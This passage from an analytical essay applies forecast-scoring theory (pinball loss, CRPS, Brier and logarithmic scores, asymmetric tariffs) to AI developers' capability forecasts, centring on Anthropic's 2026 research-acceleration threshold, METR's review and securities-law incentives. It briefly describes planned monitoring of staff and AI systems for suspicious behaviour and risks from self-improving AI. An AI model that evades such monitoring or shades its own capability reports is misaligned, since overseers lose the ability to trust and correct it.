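Asking directly for the spread does not work either, because no score for that number alone is strictly consistent. Take the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. An owner who is certain of delivering 10 MWh should report a variance of zero, and so should one who is certain of 30 MWh. An owner who thinks the two amounts equally likely should report 100. But that owner's expected penalty for any report is the average of the two certain owners' expected penalties for the same report. A score that makes zero the best report for both of them therefore also makes it the best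 report for the uncertain owner.

The same argument rules out a score for the width of an interval. Gneiting also proves that no such score exists for conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. A regulator might well want to know how much damage a system would do on average in the worst 5% of cases, but it could not use a score to reward an honest answer to that question alone.

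The regulator can get around this by asking for more than one number. A score can elicit the variance jointly with the mean (*Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts*, 2021). The owner reports its mean output, 25, and the mean of its squared output, about 767, and the regulator subtracts 25² to get a variance of 142. For an interval, the regulator asks for both ends and scores each as a quantile.

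### Scoring several quantiles or a whole distribution

When a forecaster reports several quantiles, the designer can score each one with the pinball loss at its own level and add up the results. Each report affects only its own term, so the forecaster does best by reporting every quantile honestly. Pinson and colleagues used a score of this kind in 2006 to compare their three methods for forecasting wind power, with 18 quantiles from 5% to 95%. One method's quantiles missed their stated levels by 0.46 percentage points on average and another's by 0.69. Counting only how often outcomes fell below the quantiles would have favored the first method, but the second scored slightly better because its ranges were narrower.

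With ever more quantiles, this turns into the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which applies to a whole distribution. The usual way to write it starts from thresholds. For every threshold t, the forecast implies a probability F(t) that the outcome will be at or below t. Once the outcome is known, the right answer for each threshold is 1 or 0, and the score adds up the squared errors:

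CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt

The last term is 1 if the outcome y is at or below t and 0 otherwise. If the wind farm delivers 20 MWh, the owner's forecast has a CRPS of 3.3 MWh. If the owner had forecast 25 MWh with certainty, the CRPS would be 5 MWh, the same as the absolute error.

A designer who cares most about low output can multiply the squared error at each threshold by a weight, for example 3 below 15 MWh and 1 above. The forecaster still does best by reporting its true probabilities, because they minimise the expected squared error at every threshold whatever the weight. A similar scheme gives different weights to different quantile levels.

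The weights must not depend on the outcome. Suppose the designer triples the whole penalty whenever output falls below 20 MWh, reasoning that accuracy matters most on calm days. Gneiting shows that a forecaster should then report as if those outcomes were three times as likely relative to the others. Under squared error, the wind farm's owner would lower its report from 25 to 20 MWh. Weighting by outcome is probably the easiest mistake to make here, because it sounds the same as weighting by threshold.

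Proper scores can still penalise some mistakes more than others. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) compared forecasts that are too wide with forecasts that are too narrow by the same factor. The narrow forecast does better under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), but the wide one usually does better under the logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability the forecast gave to what happened. For a normal distribution with the right mean, halving the standard deviation adds 0.81 to the expected logarithmic penalty, while doubling it adds only 0.32. Under the CRPS, doubling adds twice as much to the expected penalty as halving.

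These differences affect how forecasters rank. Buchweitz and colleagues re-ranked ten leading teams from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths in the United States. On average, the four teams with the widest forecasts placed two ranks higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest placed 1.75 ranks higher under the CRPS. A regulator worried about overconfident developers has some reason to choose the logarithmic score.

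Buchweitz and colleagues also argue that forecasters can gain from hedging under a proper score. Suppose a forecaster has learned the spread of past outcomes exactly but suspects that the future spread will differ, without knowing in which direction. The forecaster can then generally expect a better score by reporting a different spread from the one in the data. This is a fair warning against submitting a model's output unaltered, but a weaker objection to proper scores themselves, because a forecaster who doubts the model already believes in a different distribution and should report that one.

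If forecasters report a whole distribution, the designer may not need an asymmetric score. In *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, Wen and Pinson (2025) built a joint forecast for several wind farms by minimising a proper score that does not depend on prices. They then used the unit costs of surplus and shortage to work out what the farms should offer. On data from New York, their method improved both the forecasts and the farms' profits. A regulator could likewise reward developers for accurate distributions and apply its own view of which error is worse only when it decides what to do.

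Asking for a single quantile also has advantages. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* cites evidence that more accurate forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. If the regulator has a single decision to make and knows what each error would cost, it needs only the quantile that matches those costs, which is easier to produce and check than a distribution.

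### Yes-or-no events

Many questions about risk have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a model will pass a test of hacking skill. The forecaster reports a probability r, and the usual penalty is the Brier score, a proper score equal to (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. A regulator that worries more about missed dangers than false alarms may be tempted to triple the penalty when the event happens.

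If the forecaster believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is then

3p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

The penalty is lowest where the slope with respect to r is zero:

−6p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 0, so r = 3p / (1 + 2p).

For p = 10%, this gives 0.3/1.2, or 25%, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. In general, tripling the penalty triples the reported odds. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1% reports 2.9%, and one who believes it is 50% reports 75%.

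A reader who knows about the factor of three can undo the distortion, but it is better for the regulator to build the correction into the score. The regulator asks for the true probability, converts each report of p into 3p/(1 + 2p), and applies the tripled penalty to the converted number. A forecaster who believes 10% then does best by reporting 10%, because the formula converts it to 25%, the number that minimizes the expected penalty. Gneiting credits Osband with the general principle that a score consistent for one quantity can be adapted to any one-to-one transformation of that quantity.

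The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 how to build asymmetric proper scores from decisions. Suppose an official takes precautions when the reported probability is above a threshold t. The penalty is t for a needless precaution and 1 − t for a missed event. Precautions are then worthwhile exactly when the true probability is above t, so a forecaster who shares the penalties has no reason to misreport. With many officials who have different thresholds, the score is the sum of their penalties, with a weight for each threshold. This sum is still proper because honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty at every threshold. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 have a weight of 2, the sum is the Brier score.

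A regulator that would act on small risks can put extra weight on low thresholds. Suppose it uses a weight of 20 for thresholds below 20% and a weight of 2 for thresholds above it. The table compares the expected penalties of a forecaster who believes the probability is 10%.

| Report | Brier score | Brier score, tripled if the event happens | Extra weight on low thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.349 |
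| 10% | 0.090 | 0.252 | 0.324 |
| 25% | 0.113 | 0.225 | 0.437 |

The forecaster does best by reporting 25% under the tripled score and 10% under the threshold score, even though the threshold score then gives a missed event a penalty of 2.34, compared with 0.81 under the Brier score.

The threshold score works because it raises the penalty for false alarms as well as for misses. For a report of 10%, the false-alarm penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.10. Each unit of weight at threshold t adds 1 − t to the penalty for a miss and t to the penalty for a false alarm, so at a threshold of 10% the penalty for a miss rises nine times as much. If a designer raises only the penalty for misses, forecasters will exaggerate the probabilities they report.

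Robert Winkler published another method in 1994. Its motive, according to *Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016), is that a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should not always say 50%. If one in ten such events happens, that forecaster should say 10%, and that answer should earn the least. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020) restate the method in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*. The designer starts from a symmetric proper score, subtracts what the uninformed answer, c, would have earned, and divides by the largest possible gain on the forecast's side of c, so a correct forecast of 0% or 100% earns exactly 1.

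The table below gives the results for c = 10%, with the Brier score turned into a reward. The last three columns show the expected reward for forecasters with different beliefs.

| Report | Event happens | It doesn't | Believes 5% | Believes 10% | Believes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

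A forecaster who says 5% when the event happens receives a penalty more than ninety times as large as one who says 30% when it does not. All three forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

Winkler's method covers only yes-or-no events. Iacopini and colleagues extend it to amounts by applying it at every threshold, as the CRPS does with the Brier score. They point out that weighted versions of the CRPS emphasise parts of the scale but still penalise a probability that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Their score removes that symmetry and remains strictly proper for any c between 0 and 1. It heavily penalises distributions that are too low when c is near 1 and too high when c is near 0. They had in mind central banks, which may worry more about an employment forecast that is too optimistic than one that is too pessimistic. They tested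 the score on US employment and on oil and electricity prices.

### What forecasting platforms use in 2026

Metaculus and ForecastBench, which both score forecasts by AI systems, penalize underestimating the chance of an event as much as overestimating it. On either platform, a 10% forecast for an event that happens gets the same penalty as a 90% forecast for one that doesn't.

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast public questions, including many about AI. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that all Metaculus scores derive from the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The Baseline score rescales this so that a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Someone who forecasts an 80% chance of yes gains 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no. Metaculus sets the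 zero point at 50% however rare the event is, whereas Winkler would have used the base rate.

Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score to the Brier score because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, where many consequential events lie. A forecaster who believes a disaster has a 1% chance but reports 0.1% raises their expected logarithmic penalty by 25%, but their expected Brier penalty by less than 1%. For rare dangers, a regulator may therefore get much of the benefit of an asymmetric score by using the logarithmic score, which also heavily penalizes near-certain predictions of events that don't happen.

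Metaculus tournaments use the Peer score, which is a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average of everyone else's. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), a benchmark in which developers enter bots for a share of $175,000 a year, compares the bots with professional forecasters using a version of this score based on forecasts at a single moment. Subtracting other people's scores does not change the incentive to forecast honestly. The prize rule can weaken that incentive, because each forecaster's share is proportional to the square of their total score, and a negative total earns nothing. A forecaster who expects a total near zero could therefore gain from a gamble. Metaculus calls the prize rule "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions.

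Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question is open, and it scores the days after an early resolution as zero. Otherwise, forecasters would benefit from initially saying nearly 100% on a question such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030, since only a yes can end the question early. A regulator that asks whether a model will reach some capability before a given date would face the same problem.

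The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, builds on the Brier score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes rounds of 500 questions, half from prediction markets and similar sites and half generated from databases. On the market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price, so that forecasters get no credit for easy questions. As on Metaculus, this is harmless because the forecaster's report does not affect the number subtracted. According to Dominus, the institute also announced that it would add quantile questions in autumn 2026. The pinball loss would be the natural choice for scoring them.

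Since March 2026 the ForecastBench leaderboard has shown a Brier Index, equal to 100% × (1 − √Brier score). Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because people find squared probabilities hard to read. They first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after two readers objected. For a single question, the square root turns the squared error into an absolute error, so the best report is 0% or 100%. The ranking is unaffected because the institute takes the root only after averaging over all questions. Kučinskas and colleagues found that with ten independent questions the best report is very close to the true probability.

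A developer that forecasts one or two results a year would not have that protection. If it believed that two independent events were each 70% likely, it would maximise its expected Brier Index by reporting 100% for both.

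## What AI developers forecast and what they gain by shifting it

AI developers' safety policies, filings with authorities and interviews already contain forecasts of the developers' own progress. Most of these forecasts lack something the scores in the previous section require, such as a date, a probability or an agreed way to measure the outcome.

### Timeline estimates under the EU Code

The EU asks for such a forecast most explicitly. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps a company can take to show that it meets them. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary and says its Safety and Security chapter concerns only a limited number of providers.

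A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework that sorts the major risks from its models into tiers the company defines and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. The company must also give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest systemic risk tier that any of its existing models has reached. These estimates can be "time ranges or probability distributions", and they may draw on surveys and on forecasts produced with other providers. The company must justify its estimates, including the assumptions and uncertainties behind them.

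A regulator could score a probability distribution, for instance with the CRPS, but it cannot score a time range unless the developer states how likely the range is to contain the date. Suppose a developer believes that it has a 10% chance of passing the next tier within 6 months, a 50% chance within 14 months and a 90% chance within 36 months. It could write "6 to 36 months" or "14 to 36 months" and defend either, although the first range has an 80% chance of being right and the second only 40%. An official who reads the second range may conclude that there are at least 14 months to prepare, when the developer believes there is a 50% chance of having less time. The phrase "reasonably foresee" does not settle which range the developer should report, because it does not correspond to any particular quantile.

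The Code's rules on frameworks include no score for these estimates and no penalty for errors. At least once a year, a company must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, but the rules do not require it to compare its earlier estimates with what happened. Under a recital, the AI Office, which supervises these companies for the Commission, should also treat information about future developments as "subject to change".

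Even so, the AI Office could build a record of the estimates. It gets access to each unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it, and every update comes with a date, a version number and an explanation of the changes. An official could compare the versions to check how accurate the estimates were. The results would be hard to compare between companies, since each defines its own tiers. Some estimates would also stay unresolved for years, because a company that has not yet passed a tier has not proved its estimate wrong. The probability of passing the next tier within 12 months would be easier to score, because the outcome would be known by the next yearly assessment and the Brier score would apply directly.

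METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). The template has a separate section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

### Forecasts in safety policies and risk reports

The conditions that trigger some safeguards include forecasts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy with a threshold for AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

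The policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" this doubling, so a forecast alone can trigger it. Including forecasts makes sense because benchmark results show how fast research was going when the company was building the tested models, and a company that waits for proof will learn of an acceleration months late. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

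Risk reports contain another kind of forecast, that something terrible will probably not happen. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

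A score based on outcomes would do little to distinguish a well-supported "very low" from a careless one. The chance of no catastrophe is 99% if the true risk is 1%, and still 90% if the risk is 10%. A year without a catastrophe therefore favors the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. For such claims, a reviewer learns more by examining the reasoning, as METR did, than by waiting for the result.

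### Public predictions and their record

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. By September 2025, this was far from true of all the world's software but much closer for Anthropic's own code, though the date when it came true there is uncertain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the company as saying in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. Although the prediction included a date and a percentage, it still has no clear result because Amodei did not specify whose code would count.

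Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this partly as intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That period has begun but not ended. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, but whether OpenAI met it depends on what an intern has to be able to do. Altman called both dates goals and said OpenAI might miss them, so they are closer to the wind farm's commitment than to a statement of belief.

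Predictions about money are easier to settle. In December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world" (Fortune, 2026). This came true. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, twelve times the figure a year earlier and more than OpenAI's.

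Other forecasts are easy to meet. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports Anthropic's June 2026 statement that, if its trend held, models could by the end of the year handle tasks that take a skilled person days. Claude Opus 4.6 could already handle tasks of 12 hours, or a day and a half of work, and that length was doubling about every four months, so one more doubling would bring it to three working days. The same month, Anthropic said that AI able to build its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026). That statement gives no date or probability, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

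These predictions are too few and too mixed to show a bias. Amodei's prediction about code was too early, at least for the world as a whole, but his revenue prediction was right. People also remember bold predictions better than cautious ones, so any list compiled afterwards will probably make developers look bolder than they were.

### Anthropic's threshold, August to November 2026

The most detailed comparison of a developer's report with its evidence concerns the doubling threshold. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores of unreleased models, internal training data, forecasts for future models and access to its researchers. With this access, METR could compare a private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one.

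| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on whether progress has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version | Central estimate just below 2, and above 2 "plausible" |
| Late September | Document on Claude Opus 5.5 | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
| 2 November | First amendment to Anthropic's prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
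| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Figures in the private version imply 1.97 |
| 9 November | Document on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, because of what it expects |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the two August versions. Anthropic wrote privately that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might still exceed 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

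The public wording, "less than a factor of 2", was true of the 1.97 estimate, but readers can't tell from it whether the chance that the true factor was above 2 is 1% or almost a half. Suppose Anthropic's belief was a normal distribution centered on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that the true factor was above 2 would then be 46%. If we shift the center down to 1.85 because Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, the probability is still 31%. A regulator would have learned far more by asking for this probability than by being told that the central estimate was below 2.

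METR found that the public report understated the acceleration, but did not find that its conclusion was wrong. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, lean towards thinking that the models had not.

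No one can yet settle what the right answer was. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main statistical estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The policy also uses a different baseline, comparing the current pace with the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If progress was unusually slow before October 2025, METR's factor of 2 would overstate how close the company is to its threshold. A scheme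 that fined Anthropic for its August statement would first need a rule for choosing among these estimates.

The answer also depends heavily on the question. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, but the gap between 12 and 2 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was wrong. A researcher can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and then wait just as long for a training run to finish, so there are several honest answers to "How much does AI speed up your research?"

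Anthropic's announcement of 10 November is a forecast, because the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the filing does not name the models, the amount of acceleration or the date. If Anthropic's progress turned out to be 1.6 times the baseline in 2027, nobody could say whether the forecast had failed or had not yet come due. The forecasts behind the announcement may be quite precise, but Anthropic redacted the ones it had shown METR, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Since METR has seen some of those forecasts, it could compare them with the results once the models exist, even if it could publish only a score.

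### What the August report does not reveal about motive

Anthropic's forecast was too low, but that error alone does not show that the company chose a low figure to stay below its threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Both also underestimated the speedup, though neither had a threshold to stay under. An examiner would need dozens of independent forecasts to tell shading from honest error by counting misses, and here there is only one from Anthropic.

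The two August texts can be compared more directly, because an examiner who can read a forecaster's internal estimates does not have to infer its beliefs from its errors. In the private version, the company wrote that the factor might plausibly be above 2, while the public version left readers with the impression that it was not. The company wrote both versions from the same evidence, so a mistaken forecast cannot explain the difference. Commercial secrecy could explain it, as could ordinary simplification for the public or a preference for the less alarming wording, and the texts are not enough to tell which it was. Still, the comparison suggests that a regulator could learn more from access to internal estimates than from years of scores.

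*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data. An evaluator that depends on such access has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, although METR published a criticism in this case.

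### Who gains from which forecast

Investors pay for growth, so a company raising money gains if they believe its technology is improving fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as claiming in its filing of 26 October that self-improving AI is the core of its business plan and that the company would lose to its rivals without it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the stock market listing is expected to add pressure to deliver profits. Researchers who want to work at the frontier also have a reason to join the company that seems to be ahead.

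Developers can also often gain policy influence by forecasting fast progress. A government that expects powerful AI within two years will listen to the companies that build it, and may grant them faster permits or tighter limits on foreign competitors. It may also regulate them. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that self-improving AI could come soon and argued for a pause in development, provided that other leading companies in several countries stopped too. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A forecast of rapid progress supports that request whether or not the forecaster believes it.

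Safeguards give developers a reason to forecast later dates. Once it has met its threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are safe, and a search for weaknesses that outperforms all its bug-bounty participants combined. These measures cost money and slow people down. Under the EU Code, a company that forecasts an early date for the next tier also draws attention to whether the safeguards for that tier will be ready.

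A developer can make separate forecasts for each audience, telling investors that capabilities are rising fast and regulators that the risk is low, and both may be true. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger from AI is grave, reads Anthropic's filing as an example of both, in which the company plays down the risks while promising self-improving AI. The incentives conflict only when the same number matters to both audiences, as the doubling of research speed does. A high figure excites investors but also triggers safeguards, so an outsider can't tell whether a high or low figure would benefit the company more without knowing how much each effect matters to it.

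Developers also gain from accurate forecasts. A developer that is often wrong loses credibility with the officials it wants to persuade, and its managers need good forecasts to decide how many chips to order. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, so the company has a strong internal reason to want accurate forecasts. Many of the people who make these forecasts have also held their views for years, since before they had shares to sell. But sincere forecasts can still be biased, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company.

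Competition gives developers another reason to be vague. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the grounds that rivals could use the missing details to speed up, but admitted that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's conclusions. A vague forecast reveals less to rivals and can hardly be wrong. Penalties for error make vagueness even more attractive unless the regulator specifies the form of the answer.

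### The one-sided penalty in US securities law

US companies already face a penalty for wrong forecasts, but mostly when they predict too much. Investors who bought shares at an inflated price may sue when the price falls. If a company predicts too little, the price rises later and shareholders are pleased. People who sold too early can sue in principle, but they seldom do.

The penalty is mild for companies that are already publicly traded. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, investors must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 added a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. A company can defeat a private suit if it labeled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might cause a different result, or if investors fail to prove that it actually knew the forecast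 was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still bring its own case.

Congress excluded from the safe harbor statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Buyers in such an offering have little history to judge by and know far less than the seller. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is for an initial public offering, so the safe harbor does not protect its statements about future models.

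Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 sets a stricter rule for such filings. If the registration statement contained a materially untrue statement or a misleading omission when it took effect, buyers can recover their losses from the company without showing that it knew or was careless. Someone who bought at an offering price of $50 and sold at $30 could claim up to $20 a share, less any part of the fall that the company can show had other causes. If the shares had risen to $80, the buyer could claim nothing. A forecast is not an untrue statement just because events prove it wrong. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false for that reason, but that a company may be liable if it misleads investors by leaving out facts about the basis of the opinion. Courts also take specific warnings into account, even outside the safe harbor.

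In the terms of the Dutch settlement, the law penalizes a shortage but not a surplus. The unit cost of a surplus is therefore zero, which makes the level u/(u + v) zero, so a company with no other interests would forecast the lowest result it thought possible. It can also avoid the penalty by forecasting nothing. US companies going public usually do this by leaving profit forecasts out of their prospectuses. A Dutch firm can't, because TenneT charges it for its imbalance even if it files nothing.

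The incentive reverses for forecasts of danger. Investors sue companies over risks they left out, but rarely for warning too much. Some US appeals courts have let cases proceed against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already come true. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The law gives any company in that position a reason to make such a change.

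Anthropic thus addressed the same threshold under two different penalties. In the August risk report, a "yes" would have brought forward expensive safeguards, while in the November prospectus, a missing warning could have led to lawsuits. The answer moved in the direction these penalties encourage. But in those three months, newer models had appeared, METR had finished its investigation, and the question had shifted from observed to expected progress. Any of these could have changed the answer even without the legal risk.

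### What legal risk does to earnings forecasts

*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) examined how managers of 93 NASDAQ companies disclosed earnings news from 1981 to 1990. Managers announced bad results early about 25% of the time when the earnings surprise was large and negative, and less than 10% of the time otherwise. Skinner attributed this partly to fear of lawsuits, because an early warning shortens the period in which investors buy at too high a price. Managers usually announced good news as a number or range for the year's earnings, and bad news as a qualitative remark about the current quarter.

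Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002), in *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure*, found that managers in Canada, where shareholders sued less, forecast more often, further ahead and more precisely than managers in the United States. Only American managers were more likely to forecast in quarters when earnings fell. The two countries differ in other ways, but the safe harbor of 1995 allows a comparison within the United States. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that American technology and pharmaceutical companies issued more forecasts in the year after Congress passed it, and that the increase was greater for companies at higher risk of a lawsuit. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied 827 class actions over disclosure and found that companies told investors less after a suit.

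Most of this evidence concerns whether managers forecast and how precisely, rather than how far they shift a given number, partly because forecasting is voluntary. A manager who fears a lawsuit can drop the forecast, leaving researchers no error to measure. A regulator that copied the one-sided penalty without making forecasts compulsory should therefore expect fewer and vaguer forecasts before it sees cautious ones.

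Anthropic's financial projections are consistent with caution. In *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment cites press reports that Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026. Rijo reports results of $11.6 billion and $974 million, so revenue was 6% higher than projected and profit 74% higher. Anthropic had also warned that it might not stay profitable, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the following quarter. However, one good quarter at a company growing this fast is weak evidence of caution, because almost any forecast based on past results would have been too low.

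Rogers and Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, come closest to measuring shading. They found that managers bias their forecasts in the direction that benefits them, and do so more when investors have trouble telling whether a forecast is honest. Investors can compare an earnings forecast with audited accounts a few months later, but a forecast of when AI will double the pace of research has no audited outcome, and the company that makes it holds most of the evidence.

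## Setting an asymmetric tariff for a developer's forecast

A regulator that knows what a developer gains from a misleading forecast can set penalties that cancel the gain. Suppose it asks a developer how many months will pass before one of its models can complete at least half of a fixed set of engineering tasks without help, where each task takes a skilled person a week. The numbers in this example are invented, and the calculations don't come from a published study.

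The developer reports a forecast of r months, and the capability arrives after T months. The developer pays a for each month the capability arrives ahead of the forecast, or b for each month it arrives late. A regulator that is afraid of being caught unprepared might choose a = 4 and b = 1.

The best report is the quantile at level b/(a + b), as it was for the wind farm's programme. Here that level is 20%.

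Suppose the developer's belief about T is lognormal, so the logarithm of T follows a normal distribution. This suits waiting times, which can't be negative but can be very long. With a median of 24 months and a log standard deviation of 0.8, there is about a two-thirds chance that the capability arrives between 11 and 53 months from now. The 20% quantile is 24 × exp(0.8 × −0.84), or about 12 months. The mean is 33 months, higher than the median because there is a small chance of a very long delay.

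| Report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 12 months (20% quantile) | 24.7 |
| 24 months (median) | 34.0 |
| 33 months (mean) | 51.4 |

A minister who reads "12 months" as the developer's central estimate will expect the capability in a year, although the developer thinks there is an 80% chance it will take longer.

### Adding an outside stake

Now suppose the developer gains k for each month later its report is, perhaps because the regulator will then let it postpone expensive safeguards. If F(r) is the chance of arrival before the forecast date, moving that date one month later costs a × F(r) on average, saves b × (1 − F(r)) and earns k. These amounts balance at the level

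(b + k) / (a + b).

A negative k means the developer gains from an early date, for instance because investors like it. The tariff in the table stays at 4 and 1.

| Stake k per month | Level | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | Now |
| 0 | 20% | 12 months |
| 1 | 40% | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 50% | 24 months |
| 2 | 60% | 29 months |
| 3 | 80% | 47 months |
| 4 | 100% | No upper limit |

At k = 4, a later forecast date earns the developer as much per month as the regulator charges for early arrival, so the developer never has a reason to stop moving the date later. The forecast depends on the developer's belief only if k lies between −b and a. Outside that range, the developer says "now" or "never", and the regulator learns only whether the developer gains from an earlier or a later date.

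To get the median, the regulator needs (b + k)/(a + b) = 1/2, which gives

a = b + 2k.

With k = 1 and b = 1, the regulator should charge 3 for early arrival. It doesn't need to know anything about the developer's forecast to set this charge, because the developer's belief does not appear in the condition.

The correction works for other quantiles too. The regulator starts with the tariff it would use if the developer had no stake, adds k to the charge for early arrival and subtracts k from the charge for late arrival. This charges the developer an extra k × (r − T). The developer gains k × r from its report, so it is left with k × T, which does not depend on the report. A regulator that wants the median starts with equal charges, so the corrected charges differ by 2k.

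An asymmetric tariff can therefore remove a bias as well as cause one. With a stake of 1.5, a developer charged 4 and 1 forecasts its median, while equal charges of 2.5 would lead it to forecast its 80% quantile, 47 months.

### A stake the regulator can't measure

All of this depends on knowing k, which the regulator could in principle estimate from past forecasts. If 40% of outcomes came before the forecast date under the tariff of 4 and 1, the implied stake would be 0.40 × 5 − 1 = 1. But even with 100 independent forecasts, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.5, and a developer that makes two forecasts a year would take 50 years to make that many.

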